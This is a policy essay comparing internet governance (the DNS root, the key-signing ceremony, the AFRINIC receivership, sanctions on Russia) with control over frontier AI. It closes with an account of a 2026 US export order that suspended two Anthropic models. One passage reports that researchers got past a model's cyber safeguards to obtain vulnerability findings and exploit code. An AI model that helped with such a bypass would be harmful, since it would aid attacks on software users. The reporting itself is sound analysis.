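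ICANN has since announced plans to retire .su because the Soviet Union no longer exists, not as a delayed sanction. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* noted at the time of the refusal that Marby's letter did not rule out retiring the domain under a general policy.

### What American law can still do

After the 2016 handover, ICANN remained a California nonprofit subject to American law. American courts can hear claims against it, and American sanctions law bars it from dealing with listed people and governments unless the Treasury grants a licence or an exemption applies.

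In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, people with unpaid American court judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks asked for control of .ir, Iran's country domain, as compensation. A federal appeals court in Washington refused in August 2016 because seizing the domain would have harmed too many third parties. The court left open whether a country's domain is property that creditors can seize.

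European law creates the same difficulty for RIPE NCC. When the board announced its resolution, a member, Bengt Gördén, asked whether the registry would have to obey Dutch sanctions and what it would do if the law made neutrality impossible. Another member, Nick Hilliard, confirmed that the registry must comply with Dutch and EU sanctions, but nobody in the exchange answered the second question.

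Lischewski thinks American influence over ICANN matters much less than it did before 2016, and that California law is a "residual" point of attack for critics. This seems right for the root. An American order to delete a country's domain would be hard to enforce outside the United States, because each resolver's operator chooses which root to use. It would also give other governments a strong reason to choose a different root.

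Sanctions had a much greater effect on cloud services and certificates, because a company can refuse one customer without disrupting service for the others. Frontier AI is more like these services than like the DNS root. Most foreign users reach the leading models through a company's servers, and the company's home government can order it to stop serving them. ICANN's restraint towards Russia is therefore weak evidence that an AI company could stay neutral in a war.

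### Iran's national network

Iran has prepared for a different kind of separation. Its National Information Network keeps domestic services, such as banking and government sites, on servers and routes inside the country, so the state can cut its links abroad while much of daily life continues.

In November 2019 Iran cut off most of its internet for several days, and has imposed further shutdowns since. Epifanova explains that Iran could shut down the internet nationwide because its foreign traffic passed through a few choke points and the state controlled its small number of providers. At the time, Russia had more than 40 providers with connections across its borders and no large choke points. Russia's 2019 law was partly an attempt to gain through regulation the control that Iran already had through the layout of its network.

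Re:Russia sees Russian censorship as following Iran's path, but thinks a fully sovereign Russian internet, where people can reach only approved sites, is still some way off. Even Iran has not left the root, which still lists its domain, .ir. When the country's links reopen, Iranians return to the same system of names as everyone else.

### Huawei's New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed a design called "New IP" to the ITU. According to the Internet Society (2020), they wanted the ITU to spend its next study period designing a new network with a new protocol system. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the common set of rules that every network uses to address and forward data, so replacing it would have been a far bigger change than adding a second list of names.

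The choice of venue was also controversial. The IETF, which is open to engineers from any company or country, maintains the existing protocol. The ITU's members are governments, so moving the work there would have given states some of the authority over the technical layer that many of them had failed to win in Dubai in 2012.

RIPE NCC advised the ITU in February 2020 not to pursue work on New IP. The IETF followed in March with its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), which edu.cn (2020) published with a Chinese translation. The IETF wrote that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the challenges in the proposal, and that a replacement designed from the top down would probably create isolated networks that could not work together. It asked the ITU to refer anyone who wanted to change IETF technology to the IETF first.

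ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, agreed, saying that nobody had yet established the need for a new protocol and that shifting the work to the ITU would duplicate what the IETF already did. By then the sponsors had renamed the proposal "future vertical communication networks". In December 2020 two ITU study groups declined to take it up and stopped discussing it until at least March 2022. According to the Internet Society, parts of it reappeared from March 2021 as separate proposals with titles such as "polymorphic networking".

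The sponsors could build such a network in China without the ITU's permission, but they needed other countries and manufacturers to adopt it. European operators would have had to buy and run the equipment, so their opposition mattered more to adoption than the objections of engineers.

### Two kinds of fragmentation

These developments, which people often group under the word "splinternet", affect different parts of the internet. Fragmentation of the technical layer means that names, addresses or protocols no longer work the same way everywhere. When content and services fragment, the common system still works, but a government or company prevents some people from using parts of it.

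| Case | What it affects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian blocking and lists of approved sites | Content and services | In wide use by 2026 |
| Withdrawal of cloud and certificate firms from Russia | Services | Partial; Russia built substitutes |
| Iran's shutdowns | Connections abroad, and so access to content | Temporary; .ir stays in the root |
| Russia's national naming system | Technical layer | A parallel copy with some sites removed |
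| Ukraine's request | Technical layer | ICANN and RIPE NCC refused |
| New IP | Technical layer | ITU study groups declined it |

The distinction is less sharp for the Russian naming system. The Internet Society considers it a fundamental break in the global system, because a second authority can now change the answers to name lookups. So far Russia has mainly used it to hide individual sites, which a resolver can do without a different root. Where .ru and .com lead to the same servers in both systems, users still share one set of names. But the copy makes a real break easier, since Russia would only have to edit the copy's top-level entries.

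### Why almost every state stays in the common root

The usual explanation for why Russia has stayed on the shared internet is that leaving would be difficult and damaging. Epifanova wrote in 2020 that no country had ever successfully created its own naming system, and that a fully separate Russian system would make Russian sites unavailable in the rest of the world.

But the Russian government has accepted serious harm elsewhere. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reported that mobile data traffic fell by as much as 40 percent in some regions in the first half of 2026. Even pro-war reporters and regional governors criticised the mobile internet shutdowns, according to The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026). Keeping data in Russia also made it easier to attack. In the autumn of 2026, Ukrainian strikes on data centres disabled almost half of the infrastructure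 of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Ukraine had moved its own critical data abroad after the invasion.

A government willing to accept losses this large would probably also leave the root if it gained enough by doing so, but it would gain very little. The root determines where .com and .ru are found but not what anyone publishes there, so a state can censor thoroughly while using the same root as everyone else. China did this from the early days of its internet by controlling providers and the points where traffic enters the country. A government has less control over a foreign AI model's answers, because the model's owner shapes them as well as deciding who may use the model.

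Staying is also safer once a state has a copy of the root in reserve. Russia can avoid the losses of leaving by using the common list, and switch to its own copy if someone removes .ru, which gives it some protection against ICANN. In September 2022 an FSB official said the state had seriously considered cutting the country off because of a wave of cyberattacks, but in November 2025 a senior lawmaker denied any plan to disconnect.

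Because ICANN refused Ukraine's request in 2022, Russia did not need to use its backup copy of the domain name system. If Marby had deleted .ru, governments with no quarrel with Ukraine would have learned that they could lose their own domains if they fell out of favour, and many would probably have made copies too.

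## Splitting control of the root among many holders

A government that distrusts the steward of a shared system can prepare a copy, as Russia did. Another remedy is to divide control so that no single holder can do much harm. Three parts of the internet's core work this way: the servers that answer queries about the root zone, the cryptographic key used to authenticate it, and the supply of internet addresses. Divided control of the servers and the key has worked for years with few problems. Dividing the supply of addresses gave Africa its own registry, but one customer's lawsuits later paralysed it.

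### Many copies of one list

Resolvers reach the root servers at thirteen addresses, labelled A to M. There are thirteen because a reply listing them all once had to fit into a very small packet. Twelve organizations run the servers, because Verisign has two of the thirteen. Nine of the twelve are American, including NASA, the Army, the Defense Department, two universities and ICANN. The others are Netnod in Sweden, RIPE NCC in the Netherlands and the WIDE Project in Japan. The twelve operators are independent of one another, and ICANN cannot give the other eleven orders.

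Each address now leads to many machines through a technique called anycast. An operator installs identical servers in different places and announces the same address from all of them, and the network carries each query to a nearby one. More than a thousand machines in over a hundred countries answer queries for the root. Operators adopted anycast widely after an attack in October 2002 flooded all thirteen addresses with traffic at once.

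All these machines serve the same file. Verisign publishes a new version of the root zone, usually twice a day, and the operators copy it. A server in Nairobi gives Kenyan users faster answers and keeps working if an undersea cable breaks, but its operator cannot add or delete a domain for anyone else. An operator who altered one copy would only make it differ from the rest, and resolvers that check digital signatures could detect most forgeries. Whoever supplies the file controls its contents, which is why the US government was alarmed when Postel redirected several operators to his own machine in 1998.

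Copying the root zone protects its availability very well. To deny it to a country, all twelve operators would have to refuse together, and even that would fail because the file is public and any resolver can store a full copy. When one operator, Cogent, stopped receiving updates for about four days in May 2024, its servers kept serving an old version and hardly any users noticed.

But foreign governments had complained in 2005 about who authorized changes to the root zone, and adding more copies could not resolve that complaint. Copying an AI model would also be riskier than copying the root zone, which is public and useless as a weapon. Anyone with a full copy of a model's weights can retrain it and use it for any purpose.

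### The key ceremony

Since July 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures, which let a resolver confirm that nobody altered the data in transit. The system, called DNSSEC, uses two keys for the root. Verisign signs the contents of the zone with a working key, which it replaces every three months. ICANN holds the key signing key, or KSK, and uses it to sign the list of currently valid keys. Resolvers store the public half of the KSK and start every check with it.

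Someone who misused the KSK could sign a false working key and use it to sign a forged root zone, but would still have to get the forged answers to people's resolvers. If nobody could use the KSK, the existing signatures would expire within months. Resolvers that check signatures would then reject every answer until their operators switched the checking off.

The private half of the KSK exists only inside tamper-resistant devices, called hardware security modules, and in encrypted backups. ICANN keeps the devices in two guarded buildings, in Culpeper, Virginia, and in El Segundo, California, where Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, places the August ceremony. Four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the buildings and follow a published script:

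1. The participants pass identity checks and enter a locked room. Cameras stream the event, and outside witnesses can attend.
2. A staff member opens a safe full of small deposit boxes. Each volunteer's box has two locks, one for ICANN's key and one for the volunteer's. The volunteer takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag and checks the bag's number against the record of the last ceremony.
3. A different staff member opens a second safe, which contains the security module and a laptop that never connects to a network.
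4. Three volunteers' cards activate the module.
5. The administrator loads a file from Verisign containing the working keys for the coming quarter. Someone reads out a short code computed from the file, and a Verisign representative confirms that it matches.
6. The module signs the keys, and staff copy the signatures for Verisign.
7. Staff switch the module off. The participants seal the cards and equipment in new numbered bags and return them to the safes.

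The volunteers are internet experts from outside ICANN and Verisign. A different seven hold credentials for each building. The first fourteen, in 2010, came from countries including Benin, Brazil, Nepal, Russia, Sweden and Uruguay, and served as individuals rather than for their governments. Another seven people, including one from China and one from Burkina Faso, held shares of a recovery key that could unlock the encrypted backups if the modules failed. Recovery requires five of the seven shares.

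### Three to act, five to block

Under a threshold rule, a key has n holders, and any k of them (the threshold) can act together to use it or misuse it. Blocking its use takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves fewer than k holders willing to act. With seven holders and a threshold of three, for example, five must refuse.

| Rule | Holders needed to act | Holders needed to block | Cards that can be lost |
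|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle columns always add up to n + 1, which is eight here. Each extra holder needed for misuse therefore means one fewer is needed for obstruction, so no threshold is safest against both.

ICANN's thresholds fit the two tasks. Signing has to happen every quarter, so the greater danger is that too few holders attend. Suppose each holder has an independent one-in-five chance of missing a ceremony. If three of the seven holders are required, too few would attend about once in 214 ceremonies, or once in fifty years. If five are required, that would happen about once in seven ceremonies, or every twenty months. Recovering the key from a backup is rarer and more dangerous, so a higher threshold makes sense there.

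The calculation assumes that holders fail independently, but in 2020 they did not. According to slides from an ICANN talk published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, the volunteers could not travel because of covid. Several of them sent ICANN staff the keys to their deposit boxes, and the staff performed the ceremony that April while volunteers watched by video. The staff signed nine months of keys instead of the usual three, to reduce the number of meetings.

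The rule of three was never the only protection, and for a time it protected hardly anything. Three volunteers normally cannot misuse the key without ICANN's help, because the module is in ICANN's safe. ICANN's staff could in principle drill the boxes open, but doing so secretly would be hard. The cameras, the published script and the auditors probably deter misconduct at least as much as the cards do. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the key without exceptions.

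Governments considering a similar rule for AI, such as splitting a model's encrypted parameters among several states, would have to check which keyholders would act together. If three of seven keyholders always follow the same government, that government can act alone when the rule requires three keyholders to agree, and can veto any action when it requires five.

The volunteers also have no real say over the root zone's contents, because the ceremony covers only the working keys. A volunteer who objected to a new domain could refuse to sign the next quarter's keys, but if enough others did the same, signature checking would eventually break for every domain in the world. That threat is too destructive to be much use in a policy dispute, which may be one reason governments have been content to leave these posts to engineers.

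### Changing the key in October 2026

ICANN had changed the KSK only once before, in October 2018, a year late because its measurements of how many resolvers were ready were unreliable. It planned the next change for 2021, but the pandemic prevented it. ICANN then abandoned a key made in 2023 because the security modules were reaching the end of their working life, and generated the present key, KSK-2024, the following year.

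A new root key becomes trusted through the old one. In January 2025, ICANN added the new key, KSK-2024, to the root zone in a list signed by the old key. Resolvers that update themselves could accept the new key only after it had appeared there for 30 days. Before the switch to the new key, ICANN reported that more than 95 percent of the resolvers supplying data had accepted it. That figure excludes resolvers that send no reports, some of which use old software.

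The new root key, KSK-2024, began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's .jp registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures. An administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, and the owner of an ASUS router found that the router recognized only the old key.

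ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. It also plans to generate another that year, using a different signature method, and to retire the current method in 2029. Each change depends on thousands of resolver operators, who have no obligation to ICANN and could refuse the new key. They accept it because the change is routine and gives ICANN no new power over them.

### Five registries with five territories

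Besides RIPE NCC and APNIC, the regional address registries are ARIN, for the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean; LACNIC, for Latin America and the rest of the Caribbean; and AFRINIC, for Africa. Each of the five makes policy with its own members.

Running an address registry gives a region more authority than hosting a copy of the root zone does, because a registry decides who receives addresses and on what terms. *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute, traces Africa's registry, AFRINIC, to a 1998 meeting in Cotonou, Benin, where African internet professionals wanted to stop relying on registries elsewhere. ICANN recognized AFRINIC in 2005.

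But the regional address registries cannot substitute for one another. If one root server fails, a resolver can query another, whereas a Ghanaian network that needs addresses from AFRINIC cannot simply join RIPE NCC instead. AFRINIC is also an ordinary Mauritian company, without the immunity from national courts that many international organizations have.

### How AFRINIC lost control of itself

IPv4, the older internet addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Most registries have few or none left, so networks buy and lease them from one another. Between 2013 and 2016 AFRINIC gave 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. At $20 each, a low price for the early 2020s, they would be worth about $126 million, or twenty times AFRINIC's annual revenue.

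In 2021 AFRINIC tried to take the addresses back, alleging that Cloud Innovation had broken its contract, but the company obtained a court order blocking the recovery. Its case involves a principle as well as money. Lu argues in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC* that a registry should keep accurate records and leave ownership, transfer and commercial use of addresses to their holders. On this view, AFRINIC had turned a record-keeping role into control over other people's businesses.

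AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings between June 2020 and October 2023, of which Cloud Innovation started more than half. One petition sought $1.8 billion in compensation, almost 300 times what AFRINIC earns in a year. In July 2021 the company had the registry's bank accounts frozen, and a court did not lift the freeze until October. The company also tried to seize all 6.9 million unused addresses that AFRINIC then held, but the court dismissed the application within days. AFRINIC had to defend these cases, many of which it won.

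AFRINIC had no functioning board from 2022. The Supreme Court of Mauritius put it into receivership on 12 September 2023, and the receiver was supposed to protect its assets and organize elections. Barhoumi and colleagues blame weaknesses inside the registry, including an unstable board, as well as the lawsuits.

The election did not take place until June 2025. Beforehand, ICANN and Tanzania's association of internet providers went to court because they feared that Cloud Innovation would influence the new board, according to Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). The court dismissed their challenges on 19 June. ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of internet providers, reported that people arrived at the in-person vote on 23 June with more than 800 supposed powers of attorney, though the registry had fewer than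 2,400 members. One member's representative tried to vote and learned that somebody else had already voted on the member's behalf, using a document the member had never issued.

The receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, suspended the election and then annulled it. ICANN's chief executive, Lindqvist (2025), accepted that annulment was a logical first step after the discovery of a forged power of attorney, but complained that AFRINIC had not answered his wider questions about outside influence. Two weeks later he objected that AFRINIC was preparing a new vote without analysing what went wrong in the first.

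After the failed election, Cloud Innovation asked the court in July 2025 to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that a supervised liquidation was the only way to protect the networks that depended on the registry. Mauritius's prime minister had AFRINIC designated a "declared company", which brought it under closer government scrutiny. AFRINIC repeated the election online from 10 to 12 September, without proxies, and its members finally chose a board.

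### The position at the end of 2026

The board still shares power with the receiver, Dabee. He applied in October 2025 to end the receivership, but Cloud Innovation opposed his discharge. In August 2026 the board needed his consent to name Mike Silber as chief executive. Silber takes office on 1 January 2027.

Even the list of who may govern AFRINIC is in dispute. In October 2026 Cloud Innovation's name appeared as a member on AFRINIC's entry in the Mauritian company register. Such an entry is the basis for rights such as voting and appointing directors (Nkosi 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). Cloud Innovation bases its membership claim on a court order of 11 June 2025, while AFRINIC relies on an oral ruling of 19 June that described Cloud Innovation as simply a customer holding addresses. The receiver has demanded that the registrar remove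 the name.

The dissolution case is also still open. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join it. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* gives February 2027 as the expected date of the next hearing, citing an unnamed judge, but no published order confirms it.

For years nobody had undisputed authority to make decisions at AFRINIC, but Africa's internet kept working because network operators route traffic themselves and AFRINIC's staff kept maintaining the records. The registry's 2025 accounts show reserves of $18.3 million, up 8.6 percent despite its legal bills. At its 38th policy meeting, held in Cape Town in November 2026, members agreed to renew their work on managing addresses, according to *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026).

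Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, took the opportunity to propose a council of state regulators above AFRINIC's technical community, and ICANN signed an agreement to support the work. Barhoumi and colleagues cite Milton Mueller's objection that ICANN was betraying its commitment to governance without state control. Mueller also suspects a double standard, because he believes the internet's technical community would never accept such a council over the European registry. His suspicion is reasonable, but governments whose networks depended on AFRINIC had also watched three years of non-state governance fail to repair it.

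### Rules for replacing a registry

The policy ICANN had for registries, adopted in 2001, explained how to recognize a new one. LACNIC and AFRINIC both joined under it. It gave no workable procedure for a registry that stopped functioning, so in 2024 the five registries began rewriting it. NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*, from the organization through which the registries coordinate, summarizes the third version:

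- Each registry would undergo an audit every five years, with a plan for correcting any serious failings.
- In an emergency, another operator could run a registry's services for up to 90 days. The registry could request this for its own services, or ICANN and two thirds of the registries could start it.
- A new registry would need the support of two thirds of the existing ones, and ICANN would review the proposal.
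- ICANN could withdraw recognition from a failed registry if two thirds of the others agreed, but rehabilitation would come first.
- Nobody could amend the rules while an emergency arrangement or a proposal to withdraw recognition was under way.

With only five registries, a two-thirds threshold is strict. Admitting a new registry takes four votes, so two registries could block it. Removing a registry takes three votes from the remaining four, so two could again block it. The registry facing removal has no vote, which is an advantage over bodies where a failing member can veto the remedy.

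The rules were due to be adopted in the last quarter of 2026, but the registries' executive council and ICANN had not yet settled the approval procedure when the draft came out. Even once in force, the rules would not bind a Mauritian judge, so ICANN could recognize a successor while a court still controlled AFRINIC's staff, money and servers. The successor would also need an up-to-date copy of the address records, and in July 2025 Lindqvist was still waiting for AFRINIC to confirm the state of its backups. The 90-day limit also looks short compared with a receivership that has lasted more than three years.

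### What a division needs

The divisions of control that worked gave their holders very little to decide. A root server operator copies a file, and a credential holder checks a bag and inserts a card. Neither can make money or win an argument by doing the job differently. AFRINIC had to decide whether a company could keep assets worth more than the registry, and a holder with that kind of power needs protection from the people it rules against. Most decisions about frontier AI, such as who may use a model and for what, are closer to AFRINIC's work than to that of root server operators or credential holders.

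Even a narrow task needs rules that every holder accepts and that stay in force during a dispute. The root server operators agree on where the root zone file comes from, and the key-signing ceremony follows a script. AFRINIC's community had written its policies, but Mauritian company law ranked above them, and nobody had agreed beforehand which would prevail. An AI arrangement spread over several countries would have the same weakness wherever local courts had authority over a keyholder or data centre, unless a treaty protected it.

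Holders will sometimes fail whatever the rules, so someone must be able to take over. If one root server operator fails, the other eleven take over automatically because they already have the file. ICANN can replace a credential holder between ceremonies, and the key has been changed twice. Africa had one registry and no substitute, so a division meant to give the continent more control over its addresses left it dependent on one court's schedule.

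## The American order that cut foreigners off from two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, wrote to the AI company Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. He required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use them. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that evening. Nobody could block Lutnick, whereas the dispute over Africa's address registry has dragged on because several parties can block one another. The United States had the final say over these two models, but it was not a single steward for AI, since other countries and companies had capable models.

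### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work under its Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

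Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. Earlier that year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the order expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models.

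### The scope of the order and its legal basis

The licence requirement covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

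The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lawyers at Spencer Fane say Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for Americans too. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

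American export law lets the Commerce Department write privately to a company and inform it that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security, a legal journal, explains that officials had sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers:

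- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- A regulation allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Both legal grounds were weak. Foreign customers send text to a server and get text back without ever receiving a copy of Claude, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. An Anthropic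 customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order.

Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June for his legal authority and his evidence. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

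### The security case

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials had a serious argument for acting at once. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and its underlying model had abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. The company had also said that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. If officials did not yet know how much Amazon's method could unlock, each day of delay gave a hostile intelligence service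 time to use it. The government could also reverse a suspension, unlike a successful attack on a power grid or a bank.

The conservative outlet RedState reported in *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) that an unnamed official added that government systems needed several weeks of strengthening first, and that Anthropic had declined an earlier request to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both sources had an interest in the matter, and they may have been talking about different agencies.

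Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

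The company was judging its own product, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". The department has not published that evaluation, so the government may have known more than it disclosed.

The public evidence supports a short pause better than a ban based on nationality. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign intelligence service could use an account registered to an American. A British hospital posed no obvious threat. Officials probably chose nationality because export law is built around it.

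Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Whether the motive was security or politics, foreign governments had reason to worry, because they could lose access over a risk they had not created or a quarrel between an American president and an American company.

### How access returned

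Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Access came back in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organizations |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved American organizations, with talks continuing about others |

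The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 approved organizations. Lutnick listed them in an annex to a second letter. The letter also allowed foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

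On the same day, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI had received no public order like Anthropic's, but it had agreed to limit the release at the administration's request. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE. Kessler explained the incentive to cooperate in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. After June, the United States could influence who received a new model without issuing a formal order.

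Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also promised officials computing power for their research and early access to important new models. It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 18 days offline.

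Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers found that his letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The settlement was between one government and one company, and Anthropic made all of its promises to Washington. In September, Lutnick described the new relationship in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) by saying, "They've done what we asked." Foreign governments got Fable 5 back without gaining any say over any future suspension.

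Forethought had doubted that a company could keep final control of frontier AI, because its home government could take over. In June the American government overrode Anthropic's control by deciding who could use the models, without taking custody of them. The government is unlikely to give up that power willingly. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

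### What the allies said

The European Commission responded on Sunday, two days after the order. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reported the next day that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk.

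Politicians were blunter. Rennolds collected responses from France, Britain and the Netherlands in *'Wake-up call': Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access*. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe and the only serving minister in the collection, wrote that Europe could not settle for being an open market dependent on technologies that others controlled. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could "unplug" infrastructure that France did not control. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders just wanted access to Fable 5 restored.

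Downing Street lobbied the White House for several days for a British exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. American officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to all countries. The relaxation for Fable 5 did apply to all countries, so Britain gained nothing from its close relationship with the United States in that case.

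Austria proposed to host Anthropic. Moving the company would have been hard because taking the two models out of the United States was itself an export that needed Lutnick's permission. Every country outside the European Union would also have had the same complaint about a different home government, much as NTIA had predicted in 1998 about moving ICANN's headquarters.

The most careful response was *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body. The council argued that the "kill switch", a threat people had often invoked, had become real. It cited two precedents: Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court had lost access to American digital services under sanctions. The council also warned that hosting data and computing equipment in France might strengthen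 France's bargaining position but would not stop an American company from switching off its service. Plans to reassure governments by spreading data centres among several countries therefore need to settle who can give orders to the operator.

### "Trusted partners" at Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). They discussed a way around the ban in which the United States would recognize "trusted partners", either countries or companies, and let them use the most advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. The talks were mainly with Lutnick and took place around the opening dinner, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss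 AI access deal for trusted allies*.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, appealed to American commercial interests, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest, and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. In these remarks, neither leader disputed Washington's right to supervise the companies, but both wanted assurance that supervision would not cut off their access.

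The summit produced no such assurance. In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (G7, 2026), the leaders asked finance officials to discuss the risks of frontier AI and cyber experts to share more information. They did not mention access or trusted partners. Their call for all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" came in a passage about energy and other commodities. At his closing press conference, Macron (*G7*, 2026) announced an agreement to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models. He said ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

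The phrase "trusted partners" changed meaning between June and September. Lutnick used it on 26 June for his list of approved American organizations, and by September it was the name of a programme that gave companies early access to new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders understood little about the programme's membership. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had decided not to publish the framework behind the programme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

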